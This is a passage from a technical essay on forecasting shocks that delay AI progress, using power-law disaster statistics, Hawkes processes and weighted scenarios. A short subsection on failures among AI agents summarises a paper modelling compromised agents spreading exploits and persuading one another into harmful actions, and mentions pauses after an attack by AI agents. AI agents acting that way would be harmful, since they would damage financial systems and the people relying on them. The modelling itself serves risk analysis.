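where the xᵢ are the events above the threshold. Suppose a forecaster has records of five stalls, lasting 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 4 years, and uses a threshold of 0.5 years. The estimate of α is 1.2. Without the four-year stall it would be 2.0, so a single event moves the estimate from a clearly infinite variance to the edge of a finite one. The standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of events, so pinning α down to within 10% takes about 100 of them.

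### Macroeconomic disasters and the factor 1/(1 − b)

A country cannot lose more than 100% of its output, but a power law has no upper limit. Barro and Jin (2009), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, get around this by working with

z = 1 / (1 − b)

where b is the fraction lost. The variable z is the ratio of normal output to output in the disaster. It equals 2 for a loss of half and 10 for a loss of 90%, and it goes to infinity as the loss approaches 100%.

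Barro and Jin used 99 falls in consumption and 157 falls in GDP, each of about 10% or more. A single power law predicted too few of the largest falls, so they fitted a double power law, which has one exponent below a cutoff and a smaller one above it. For consumption, the best cutoff was a fall of 27.5%, with 77 falls below it and 22 above. They estimated the exponent above the cutoff at about 5, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 7.

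That figure is the exponent of the density. In a revised version under the same title, Barro and Jin (2011) switched conventions, and the same consumption data gave an α of 4.16, with an interval of 2.66 to 6.14. The second number is the right one for calculating how often a disaster exceeds a given size. A fall of 27.5% corresponds to a z of 1.38, and a fall of 50% to a z of 2, so the share of disasters that more than halve consumption is

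(22 / 99) × (1.38 / 2)^4.16 = 4.7%

or about one in 21. At the disaster rate of 3.8% a year in this dataset, a country would suffer one about every 550 years. Using 5.16 by mistake would lower the share to 3.3%. The uncertainty in α matters more, since its 95% interval alone allows anything from 2.3% to 8.3%.

The threshold also affects the fit in these data. When Barro and Jin raised the minimum fall from about 10% to 15%, the exponent of the single power law for consumption dropped from 6.3 to 5.5, which suggests that the smaller disasters had distorted it. The upper exponent of the double power law changed little for consumption, from 4.16 to 4.05. For GDP it rose from 3.5 to 4.8, although its confidence interval hardly changed.

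A fitted tail has an advantage over a list of past disasters because it allows for shocks larger than any on record. The largest recorded fall in consumption is 68%, so drawing sizes only from the list would give anything worse a probability of zero.

### Wars and epidemics

The tails for deaths are much heavier. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested Lewis Fry Richardson's claims that war sizes follow a power law and that wars begin as a Poisson process. Both claims fit the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003, though the power law applies only to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Clauset gives the density exponent as 1.53, so α is 0.53, which implies an infinite mean.

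Cirillo and Taleb's data cover 565 conflicts since AD 1, including civil wars and mass killings by dictators. The death tolls include civilians. From the 331 conflicts above the threshold, they estimated a ξ of 1.5, which corresponds to an α of 0.67. Because ancient death tolls are unreliable, they repeated the estimate on random resamples of the data, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of them.

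The true mean cannot be infinite, because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore rescale death tolls so that the whole world population corresponds to infinity, fit the tail, and convert the result back. After adjusting past wars to today's population, they get a mean of 37 million deaths for conflicts above their threshold, about twice the average of the recorded conflicts. The difference comes from wars larger than any in the record, so the estimate depends on the tail keeping the same shape well beyond the recorded conflicts, none of which killed more than 19% of humanity.

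Marani and colleagues measured the intensity of epidemics by deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 have known death tolls, and estimated a ξ of 1.40, or an α of 0.71. They left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended, so the result describes epidemics that ended without them. In a 2020 article covering about 2,500 years, Cirillo and Taleb also found an extremely heavy tail in pandemic deaths.

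| Source | Record | Events in the tail | Quantity measured | Tail exponent, α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barro and Jin | Falls in consumption | 22 of 99 | 1/(1 − b) | 4.2 |
| Barro and Jin | Falls in GDP | 21 of 157 | 1/(1 − b) | 3.5 |
| Clauset | Interstate wars, 1823–2003 | 51 of 95 | Battle deaths | 0.53 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Conflicts, AD 1–2015 | 331 of 565 | All deaths | 0.67 |
| Marani and colleagues | Epidemics, 1600–1945 | 151 of 395 | Deaths per year as a share of world population | 0.71 |

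The number of epidemics per year has varied ninefold, and the estimated yearly chance of one as intense as the 1918 influenza has ranged from 0.27% to 1.9%. Marani and colleagues now expect one that intense about every 400 years, but think environmental change could triple the yearly chance in the coming decades. They put the return time for an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 at 59 years. A forecast that includes pandemics should therefore combine a fixed distribution of sizes with a hazard rate that changes over time.

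### Have large wars become rarer?

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, concluded that the likelihood of a large war has not changed in 200 years, even though there have been few large interstate wars since 1945. Other scholars, most prominently Steven Pinker, see a lasting decline in violence.

Clauset counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it in the top quarter. Such wars began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether luck could explain the difference, Clauset simulated thousands of alternative histories, keeping the date of each war but drawing its size at random from the whole record. In 62% of them, at least one 64-year period was as peaceful as the years after 1940, or more so. The present pattern would have to last about another century to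 be statistically distinguishable from luck.

The sizes of wars vary so much that the test would easily miss a moderate decline. Clauset accepts that the causes of war may have shifted and argues only that the shift cannot have been dramatic.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to measure deaths relative to world population. Pinker does, which is reasonable for describing an individual's risk. Clauset objects that the population has grown so much that this measure nearly always shows a decline. Cirillo and Taleb find no significant trend even after adjusting for population. In their unadjusted data, conflicts with at least five million deaths come 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one is weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

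The answer affects a takeoff forecast less than the intense debate might suggest. If large wars now begin half as often as before, and war accounts for every shock in the standard example, the chance of a shock within five years falls from 22% to 12%. The estimates of the rate of global economic disasters differed by much more than a factor of two.

Wars may also not follow a Poisson process. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) modelled each pair of countries separately and found that the intervals between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law. Quick relapses into war and very long periods of peace are therefore more common than a constant rate would predict. The worldwide count can still look like a Poisson process, because merging many independent sequences tends to produce one.

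### Losses have a limit, but delays do not

A shock can't destroy more than 100% of the world's AI chips. Under exponential growth, the delay from losing a fraction b of compute is proportional to the logarithm of 1/(1 − b), so it grows slowly even as the loss becomes nearly total. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and resumes that rate from the lower level, losing 90% causes a delay of 2.4 years, losing 99% causes 4.8 years and losing 99.9% causes 7.2 years.

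If z follows a power law, its logarithm follows an exponential distribution, and so does the delay. A heavy tail in losses therefore produces only a thin tail in delays. With Barro and Jin's exponent of 4.16 and compute growing 2.6-fold a year, the delay beyond the cutoff would average only three months.

That conclusion depends on using z. Cirillo and Taleb fit a power law to a stretched scale that is proportional to log z if we ignore the minimum size of a conflict. If compute losses followed their pattern, delays would have a power-law tail too. The two assumptions differ most for losses close to 100%, where neither record has any data.

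The length of a stall has no such ceiling. A ban on AI research or a blockade of chip exports could last one year or fifty. Very late arrival dates therefore probably come mainly from long stalls. A near-total loss could also cause a long stall, for example if it killed the engineers who know how to rebuild the factories.

### Deaths are not delays

The exponents for wars and epidemics describe deaths, so a forecaster cannot simply apply them to the length of a stall. If stalls had a minimum length of six months and Clauset's α of 0.53, the standard example would have a 1.5% chance of a single stall lasting more than a century, and the mean arrival date would be infinite. For comparison, the longest interstate war since 1823 lasted 11 years.

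Clauset and colleagues found that a war's duration accounts for only 15% of the variation in severity. As of 2008, a conflict in Ethiopia had lasted 25 years with an estimated 650 deaths, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million people in the four years from 1946. The researchers attribute the largest wars mainly to escalation. In civil wars, a tenfold rise in deaths from one year to the next is about as likely as a tenfold fall, so a forecaster in the first year of a war would know little about its final death toll.

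Even if deaths determined the delay exactly, the exponent for delays could differ from the exponent for deaths, α. If the delay is proportional to deaths raised to a power c, the exponent for delays is α / c. Suppose a war with ten times as many deaths delays AI by twice as long. Then c is 0.30, and an α of 0.53 becomes 1.8, which implies a finite mean delay. If ten times as many deaths instead added a fixed number of months, the tail of the delays would be exponential.

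Output has similar problems, because an economy can shrink while its AI laboratories keep growing. Records of how long embargoes, factory closures and wartime controls lasted would be better evidence than any of these exponents, even if the samples were small.

### One long stall

To show how a heavy tail affects a forecast, suppose stalls in the standard example follow a power law with a minimum of six months and an exponent of 1.5, chosen for illustration. Their mean is 1.5 years, and half of them end within about ten months. The table compares them with exponentially distributed stalls that have the same mean, which is slightly shorter than the usual two years. The rest of the example is unchanged.

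| Total delay | Exponential stalls | Power-law stalls |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 years | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| More than 5 years | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| More than 10 years | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| More than 30 years | 1 in 340 million | 1 in 1,800 |

The power law makes moderate delays less likely and extreme ones much more likely. The mean delay is 0.375 years and the median is zero in both columns, so comparing means or medians would not show this difference.

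With heavy-tailed stalls, a very long total delay nearly always comes from one very long stall. This gives a simple approximation for large x:

P(delay > x) ≈ (expected number of stalls) × P(one stall > x)

For a delay of more than ten years, the approximation gives 0.25 × (0.5 / 10)^1.5, or 0.28%, close to the exact 0.29%. In about 95% of the runs with delays that long, a single stall lasts more than ten years. With exponential stalls, this is true of only 55% of such runs, and in the rest several shorter stalls add up to more than ten years.

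In 10,000 simulation runs, only about five would have a delay of more than 30 years. That is too few to estimate the probability reliably, but the largest-stall rule gives it directly. At an exponent of 1.5, the variance of arrival dates is infinite, so a forecaster should report percentiles instead of a standard deviation.

A heavy tail also changes how a forecaster should update during a stall. At an exponent of 1.5, the expected time left is twice the time already elapsed. After one year, a forecaster should expect two more years, and after five years, ten more. If stall lengths instead followed an exponential distribution with the same mean, the expected time left would always be 1.5 years.

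### Weitzman's argument about unknown risk

Martin Weitzman argued in 2007 that uncertainty about the scale of a risk makes its tail heavier. If growth follows a bell curve with an unknown variance, averaging over the possible variances gives a t-distribution, which has power-law tails. Extreme outcomes become more likely because the true variance might be much larger than past data suggest.

The same thing happens with stalls. Suppose a forecaster knows that stalls are exponential but must estimate their average length from n past stalls, which lasted S years in total. The chance that the next one lasts more than x years is then

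P(stall > x) = (1 + x / S)^(−n)

which is a power law with exponent n for large x. (The formula assumes that, before seeing any data, the forecaster considered every order of magnitude for the average equally likely.) If past stalls averaged 1.5 years, the chance that the next exceeds ten years depends on how many there were.

| Past stalls observed | Chance the next exceeds 10 years |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% |
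| 10 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.16% |
| Average known exactly | 0.13% |

With only three past stalls to learn from, uncertainty about the distribution of stall lengths makes a ten-year stall more than 20 times as likely, even though that distribution has a thin tail. Uncertainty about the growth exponent had a similar effect in the smooth explosion model, where the chance of waiting longer than t fell only as 1/t.

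Weitzman drew a stronger conclusion, which he later applied to climate change as the dismal theorem. If people's desire to avoid a loss grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero, the expected welfare loss from a catastrophe with such a tail can be infinite. William Nordhaus replied that this is a special case, because it requires both a heavy enough tail and those particular preferences. Limiting either the possible loss or the value people place on their last bit of consumption makes the expected welfare loss finite. Nordhaus agreed, however, that the choice of distribution matters a great deal.

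Barro and Jin reject any combination of tail and preferences that would make the risk premium on shares infinite, because investors' behaviour implies a finite one. But they concede that their data can't exclude a much heavier tail of extremely rare disasters. If such a disaster had a probability of 0.01% a year, a record of 5,000 country-years would have a 61% chance of containing none.

Nordhaus's objection is weaker for a forecast of dates, which doesn't involve preferences. With only one past stall as data, the expected length of the next one would still be infinite. But the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year is always well defined, so a forecaster with few past shocks should report that chance instead of an average date.

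## Shocks that make further shocks more likely

A war can bring sanctions, a financial crisis and a chip shortage within months, making four shocks in total. In the standard example, shocks arrive independently, so four or more would occur within five years in only about one run in 7,500.

Stock markets can badly violate the assumption that shocks are independent and come at a constant average rate. American share prices moved by more than 5% on eight days between mid-September and mid-November 2008. *Modeling Financial Contagion Using Mutually Exciting Jump Processes* (Aït-Sahalia, Cacho-Diaz and Laeven, 2010) counts only sixteen other such days since the Second World War. Under that assumption, the chance of eight in any given two months would be less than one in a trillion.

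### The Hawkes process

The statistician Alan Hawkes introduced a model of such clusters in 1971. Seismologists took it up to describe aftershocks, and it later became popular in finance. In a Hawkes process, every event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ n × r × e^(−r(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over all past shocks, and tᵢ is the date of shock i. Here μ is the base rate, which is the rate of shocks that no earlier shock triggered. (In the section on jump-diffusion, μ was the speed of progress.) The decay rate, r, sets how quickly a shock's influence fades, and the average wait between a shock and one it directly triggers is 1/r years.

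The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further shocks that each shock directly triggers. Those shocks trigger others in turn, so one spontaneous shock leads to a cluster with an average size of

1 + n + n² + … = 1 / (1 − n)

if n is below 1. Clusters begin at the rate μ, which makes the long-run rate of shocks μ / (1 − n). The branching ratio is also the share of all shocks that earlier ones triggered, as *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) notes.

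At the critical value of the branching ratio, n = 1, each shock triggers one more on average, and the long-run rate of shocks is no longer finite. Above 1, a single shock can set off a cascade that never ends. Because the number of countries that can go to war or factories that can close is limited, a ratio above 1 can only describe the early stages of a real cascade.

A shock's influence can fade exponentially, fade according to a power law, or build up before it fades. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, explain that exponential decay is the usual choice partly because it makes the calculations much easier. Earthquake models use a power law because the aftershocks of a large earthquake can continue for ten years or more. An influence that builds up first might suit sanctions on a chipmaker with months of supplies in its warehouses.

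### Fewer interrupted runs, longer delays

Suppose the standard example keeps its long-run rate of 0.05 shocks a year, but n is 0.5. The base rate is then 0.025 a year. If no shock has happened recently, the chance of none in the next 5 years is e^(−0.025 × 5), or 88%, compared with 78% for independent shocks. The shape of the decay does not affect this figure, because nothing can trigger a further shock until the first one occurs.

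The number of shocks in a long period varies much more than in a Poisson process with the same average rate. At n = 0.5, 61% of clusters contain a single shock and 13% contain four or more. The average cluster size is 2 and the average squared size, 1 / (1 − n)³, is 8. With 0.025 clusters a year, the variance of the count grows by 0.025 × 8 = 0.2 a year, four times the 0.05 for the Poisson process. In general, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 / (1 − n)².

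To see how clustering affects delays, suppose that follow-on shocks come soon after the first and that each shock in a cluster adds a stall averaging 2 years. As in the standard example, no unrelated shock begins during a stall.

| | Independent shocks | Clustered shocks, n = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 78% | 88% |
| Delay of more than 2 years | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Delay of more than 5 years | 2.4% | 3.3% |
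| Delay of more than 10 years | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Mean delay, all runs | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Mean delay, delayed runs only | 2.3 years | 4.3 years |

When shocks cluster, fewer runs are delayed, but those runs are delayed for longer in total. The mean delay across all runs is the same, yet a delay of more than ten years becomes over four times as likely, even though individual stalls last no longer than before.

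This result depends on the stalls adding up. If a second shock during a stall has no further effect, which is the standard example's usual rule, a rapid cluster causes no more delay than one shock. The mean delay then falls to 0.25 years, and delayed runs arrive about 2.1 years late. Under this rule, clustering would make the forecast more optimistic. A funding collapse during a war probably falls between these two cases, since the war will already have halted some of the work that the collapse would have stopped.

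The forecast also depends on how recently a shock occurred. If r is 1, meaning the average wait for a directly triggered shock is a year, the hazard rate jumps from 0.025 to 0.525 immediately after a shock and takes three years to fall back to 0.05. The day after a shock, the chance of no further shock within 5 years is 54%. If the average wait were ten years, that chance would be 72%, because many of the follow-on shocks would come after those 5 years.

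### Simulation by thinning

Most takeoff models are too complicated for exact formulas, so a forecaster has to simulate the shocks. The usual method is thinning, which Yosihiko Ogata adapted to Hawkes processes in 1981. It generates candidate shocks at a rate that is deliberately too high, then discards some at random. With exponential decay, the hazard rate only falls between shocks, so its current value is an upper limit until the next shock.

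1. Calculate the current hazard rate and call it M.
2. Draw a waiting time from an exponential distribution with rate M, and move forward to that date.
3. Calculate the true hazard rate, λ, on the new date.
4. Accept the candidate as a real shock with probability λ / M.
5. After an accepted shock, add n × r to the hazard rate. Whether or not the candidate was accepted, return to the first step.

Suppose a shock has just occurred, so M is 0.525, and the computer draws a wait of 1.2 years. By then the true rate has fallen to 0.176, so the candidate shock has a 33% chance of being accepted. The takeoff model runs alongside and stops progress after each accepted shock until the stall ends. Thinning produces exact shock dates, so it avoids the errors of updating the hazard only once a year.

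*Hawkes Processes Modeling, Inference and Control* (2020) describes another method, which generates shocks one generation at a time. The computer first draws the spontaneous shocks, then the shocks that each of them triggers, and so on until a generation is empty. Laub and colleagues warn that an earlier version of their own algorithm stopped after the first generation of triggered shocks, and that two later works repeated the error. In the example above, this error would lower the simulated long-run rate from 0.05 to 0.0375.

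### Several kinds of shock

Wars, funding collapses and supply failures can each trigger the others. The model then needs a matrix of branching ratios, in which nᵢⱼ is the average number of type-i shocks that one type-j shock directly triggers. Each type also has its own base rate, μᵢ, and the long-run rates solve

λᵢ = μᵢ + Σⱼ nᵢⱼ × λⱼ

Suppose each war triggers an average of 0.5 supply failures and 0.3 funding collapses, each supply failure triggers an average of 0.2 funding collapses, and all other effects are zero.

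| Shock | Base rate per year | Long-run rate per year | All follow-on shocks from one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.9 |
| Supply failure | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.2 |
| Funding collapse | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0 |

The total is again 0.05 a year. Wars make up a fifth of the shocks, but wars and their consequences account for 38% of them. Halving the rate of wars would therefore prevent almost twice as many shocks as you would expect from counting wars alone.

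With several types of shock, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix measures how much the number of shocks grows from one generation to the next. It must be below the critical value of 1 for the long-run rates to be finite. Here it is zero, because no chain of effects leads back to the type of shock that started it. A runaway cascade would need a loop, for example if supply failures also made war more likely. The climate model with five interacting tipping points also has cross-effects, but each of its events can happen only once.

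### Contagion between stock markets

Aït-Sahalia and colleagues estimated such a matrix from daily share indices for the United States and five other markets. Their data run from 1980 to 2008, except for Latin America and emerging Asia, where they begin in 1988. The model adds mutually exciting jumps to Merton's jump-diffusion. Nobody observes the jumps directly, so the researchers chose parameters to match features of the returns, such as how strongly a fall on one day predicts falls over the next three.

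They fitted the model to the United States and one other market at a time, and assumed the two markets shared a base rate and a decay rate. The table gives the branching ratios that their estimates imply.

| Other market | US jump triggers US jumps | US jump triggers jumps in other market | Jump in other market triggers US jumps | Jump in other market triggers more there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
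| Developed Europe | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Latin America | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Emerging Asia | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

Contagion runs mainly from the United States to other markets. The US market has a statistically significant effect on those of the United Kingdom, Europe and emerging Asia, but none of the effects in the opposite direction is significant. The journal version, *Modeling financial contagion using mutually exciting jump processes* (2015), also finds that the US market usually influences other markets more than they influence it.

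When the American market is paired with the United Kingdom's, its base rate is 0.40 jumps a year, but it has 4.6 jumps a year in total. By this estimate, only about one American jump in twelve is spontaneous. The pair's largest eigenvalue is about 0.91, which is close to the critical value.

The researchers checked the direction of contagion by reading press reports about 63 days on which American shares fell by more than 3%. Most episodes began with American news, though the fall in February 2007, for example, spread from China. The researchers also recovered the true parameters reasonably well from 5,000 simulated histories, but the model itself generated those histories, so this test could not show whether the model suits real markets. When fitting the model to real data, they held ordinary volatility constant, so they may have mistaken some long turbulent periods for contagion. They reply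 that changes in volatility alone do not produce extreme moves as large and frequent as those in the data.

A takeoff forecast cannot use these ratios directly, because the extra risk after a jump halves in less than two weeks and most market jumps would not delay AI. The asymmetry is more useful. A forecaster should allow a shock in a central country, such as one that makes most advanced chips, to have large effects elsewhere without assuming that shocks elsewhere affect that country as much.

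### Failures among AI agents

In a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model a fleet of AI agents in finance that are built on the same underlying AI system. One jump process strikes every agent at once, as a faulty update might. A Hawkes process, which is self-exciting, describes how one compromised agent makes failures in others more likely.

In this model, splitting a fleet into m isolated groups of equal size divides its branching ratio by m. A fleet with a ratio of 1.5 is unstable, but two isolated halves would each have a ratio of 0.75. Splitting protects only against contagion, because the common jump still hits both halves, and adding more agents does not average it away.

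Cutting technical links may also leave agents able to spread harm by persuasion. In a simpler version of the model, an exploit spreads through shared tools with a branching ratio of 0.8, which is stable. If agents persuading each other to take harmful actions adds 0.4, the total of 1.2 is unstable. The sum assumes that a persuaded agent can also pass on the technical exploit.

All these numbers are illustrative, and the work models harm from deployed agents, not the pace of AI progress. The two can be connected, since the training pauses in the summer of 2026 followed an attack by OpenAI's agents. To include agent failures, a takeoff forecaster would still have to estimate how often they lead to pauses and how long the pauses last.

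### Contagion or a common cause

Events can cluster even if none of them triggers another. A recession might cause both a war and a funding collapse, or the base rate might be high in some decades and low in others. Suppose again that the hazard rate is fixed but equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09 a year. A forecaster who sees a shock soon after starting to watch should raise the estimated rate from 0.05 to 0.082, because the high rate is now much more probable, although the true rate hasn't changed.

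Conflict data have the same ambiguity. Okamoto and colleagues found quick relapses into war between pairs of countries. A Hawkes process could produce these relapses, because one conflict would make the next more likely, but so could permanent differences between the pairs.

Suppose 10 hostile pairs each fight at a constant rate of 0.2 conflicts a year, and 90 friendly pairs at 0.002. An average pair has a 2% chance of a conflict in any year. A pair that has just had one has a 17% chance of another within a year, because it is probably one of the hostile pairs. A researcher who pooled all 100 pairs would see an eightfold increase in risk after a conflict, although no conflict had caused another.

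Whether one shock triggers another or both share a cause matters most for prevention. If wars cause funding collapses, preventing a war also prevents some collapses, but if a recession causes both, preventing the war may not. The forecasts also differ, because the extra risk from a trigger fades, while a high base rate can last for decades. *Renewal Hawkes Processes* (2025) describes a model by Angelos Dassios and Hongbiao Zhao that includes both mechanisms, but telling them apart takes even more data. Nagaraj and Lee argue that totals alone cannot separate a hidden common factor from contagion without strong assumptions. They suggest experiments that change which of their agents can communicate, but nobody can run the equivalent experiment with wars.

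*A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (2020) notes that grouping events into long periods can hide self-excitation. If directly triggered shocks came one year after their triggers on average, 37% would fall in the same calendar year as their trigger, and annual data would not show which came first.

There are also far too few events to fit such a model. At 0.05 shocks a year, a century contains about five, while a model with three types of shock needs nine branching ratios, three base rates and at least one decay rate. Clustering also makes the overall rate harder to estimate. At n = 0.5, it quadruples the variance, so a rough estimate requires nearly 1,300 years of data instead of 320.

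### What experts would have to supply

Expert judgement therefore has to supply most of the matrix. A forecaster could ask specialists for the chance that a major war would directly cause at least one serious failure in chip supply. If they answer p, the corresponding branching ratio is −log(1 − p), so an answer of 40% gives 0.51. The question should cover only direct effects because the model already adds the indirect ones. To avoid mistaking a common cause for an effect of the war, the forecaster should also ask how likely the supply failure would be if the war were prevented.

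The experts would also have to estimate how long the extra risk lasts and whether a second shock would lengthen a stall already under way. Some shocks may make later ones less likely, as when a supply failure leads governments to pay for spare factories. The formula above would have to be changed to represent this, because a large negative effect could push the hazard rate below zero. Laub and colleagues describe nonlinear versions that prevent this.

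The forecaster can check the experts' answers by calculating the long-run rates they imply and comparing them with history. If the matrix implied a global disaster every five years, at least one answer would be too high. The forecaster can then keep the long-run rate fixed and vary n, the strength of clustering. With a long-run rate of 0.05 shocks a year and no recent shock, the chance of five years without a shock is 83% if n is 0.25 and 94% if n is 0.75.

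## Forecasts built from weighted scenarios

A forecaster can build a complete forecast by describing a few separate futures, forecasting the arrival date within each, and giving each future a probability, or weight. Many specialists could provide the inputs, such as how likely a war over Taiwan is and roughly how it would affect the chip supply, but few could fill in a matrix of branching ratios.

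### Combining scenarios

Suppose the scenarios are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so that the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to one. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance of reaching the milestone by time t in scenario i, the overall chance is

F(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Fᵢ(t)

Statisticians call this a mixture. With two scenarios, shock and no shock, it is the elementary formula that connects conditional and unconditional forecasts.

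The mean arrival time, m, is the weighted average of the scenario means, mᵢ. If sᵢ is the standard deviation within scenario i, the variance is

variance = Σᵢ wᵢ × sᵢ² + Σᵢ wᵢ × (mᵢ − m)²

The left-hand sum is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew which scenario was coming, and the right-hand sum is the uncertainty added by not knowing.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 60% weight to peace, in which the milestone takes 5 years on average with a standard deviation of 1, and a 40% weight to a conflict, in which it takes 12 years on average with a standard deviation of 2. The combined forecast has a mean of 7.8 years and a variance of 14.0, of which 2.2 comes from uncertainty within each scenario and 11.8 from the difference between the scenarios' means. Learning whether the conflict will happen would remove 84% of the variance, on average, while a perfect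 takeoff model would remove at most the other 16%.

This mixture has one peak near year 5 and another near year 12. The milestone has only a 1.5% chance of arriving within six months of the mean. The median is 6.0 years and would stay there even if the conflict delayed the milestone to year 30, so it does not show where the later peak is. The median can also move abruptly. Raising the weight on conflict from 40% to 60% moves it from 6.0 to 10.1 years, while the mean rises by only 1.4 years.

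A mixture of two equally likely bell curves with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A two-year delay would therefore not create a second peak in a forecast with a standard deviation of five years.

### A Poisson process is already a mixture

The standard example is a mixture of scenarios that differ in the number of shocks before the milestone. The Poisson formula gives each scenario's weight, and each stall adds 2 years on average.

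| Shocks before the milestone | Weight | Mean arrival (years) | Chance of a delay over 5 years | Share of all delays over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 19% | 7 | 8% | 66% |
| 2 | 2% | 9 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 11 | 54% | 5% |

Uncertainty about how long stalls last and uncertainty about how many occur each contribute 1 to the variance. The total of 2 gives the standard deviation of 1.4 years found earlier.

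A forecaster working by hand might write only two scenarios, "no shock" and "one shock", with weights of 78% and 22%. The chance of a delay longer than 5 years would then be 1.8% instead of 2.4%. Repeated shocks make up less than 3% of the weight, but leaving them out reduces the chance of such a long delay by a quarter.

Forecasters who choose weights by judgement have to adjust them to the amount of work left, whereas the Poisson version does this automatically.

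### War, pandemic and depression before 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the most detailed published attempt to put probabilities on such shocks in an AI forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as transformative if it can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten conditions that must all be met by 2043, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have been met, and multiply these to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by that year.

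Three of the ten conditions require that no outside shock derails progress. The probability of avoiding derailment is 70% for wars, 90% for pandemics and 95% for depressions, which multiply to about 60%. A shock derails progress only if it delays transformative AGI past the deadline.

The war estimate combines a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 with a 75% chance that such a war would cause a long enough delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are not experts on war, so they collected other people's forecasts. In 2021, six superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) gave a median 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. At a constant hazard rate, that implies a 36% chance over fifteen years.

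Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's highest figure, 71% over fifteen years, is less reliable because it treats the share of experts who predict a war as a rough annual probability of one. About 8% of international relations experts in three yearly polls predicted a conflict within a year. But if every expert had put the risk at 8%, none of them would have predicted a war, and the share would have been zero.

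They lean towards lower figures of about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, then say they adjust substantially upwards because rapid AI progress would give rivals a reason to attack. If the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one would already be 37%, so the adjustment to 40% is small unless the risks largely overlap.

They give natural pandemics a 5% chance of derailing AGI, and engineered pandemics the same. They put the risk of a natural pandemic like the 1918 influenza at about 1% a year, or 18% over twenty years. The estimate comes from the epidemic study by Marani and colleagues, but it assumes that the tripling of risk expected over the coming decades has already happened. At the current rate of about one such pandemic every 400 years, the twenty-year risk is 5%.

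"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" counts the Great Depression as the only depression in about 200 years that clearly slowed American technology. Patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not recover until the 1960s. One such depression in 200 years gives a 10% chance of another in twenty, and the paper assumes that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043.

Without these three factors, the estimate would rise only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The factor that lowers it most is the 16% chance that computing costs will fall far enough for AGI to do an hour of human work for under $25.

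### Conditioning, timing and deadlines

Critics object that multiplying ten factors makes success look harder than it is, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Very efficient software, for instance, would reduce the number of chips the world has to build. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always produces a small number. They also discuss a famous failure of the method, Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver treated the nomination as six stages with even odds at each, although a candidate who had survived five stages would probably have been a favourite in the sixth.

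They respond that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. They assume that a world on course for AGI would have more war, more regulation and more engineered pandemics than they would otherwise expect, but fewer natural pandemics and much faster construction of chip factories. They also argue that their steps are general enough to cover most routes to AGI, and invite readers to substitute their own numbers.

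For the three shocks, the dispute about conditioning makes little difference. If the separate risks are 30%, 10% and 5%, the chance of avoiding all three must lie between 55%, if the shocks never occur together, and 70%, if the smaller risks arise only alongside war. Multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each shock gives 60%, so ignoring conditioning causes an error of at most about 10 percentage points. The objection matters much more for the technical factors, which are more numerous and have lower probabilities.

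The assumed arrival date matters more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that if transformative AGI arrives within their twenty-year window, it will probably arrive near the end. They tell readers who expect it within 5 or 10 years to use much lower estimates of the derailment risks. The table shows how large that reduction can be for the standard example's shocks and a 20-year deadline.

| Undisturbed years to the milestone | Chance that shocks delay it past year 20 |
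|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 15 | 9% |
| 18 | 31% |

The same shocks seriously threaten an 18-year project but hardly matter to a 5-year one, which has 15 years to spare. A derailment probability therefore depends on both the risk of a shock and the assumed schedule, so it can't be reused in a forecast with a different schedule.

A deadline also counts a short delay and a permanent halt as the same failure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly address this by repeating their estimate for 2100. They note that a war could stop AGI development for decades and still leave time to finish, so they raise the three factors to 90%, 95% and 98%. The product is then 84%, and the overall chance of transformative AGI is 41%. But estimates for two dates do not show how long the delays last, which a takeoff forecast needs.

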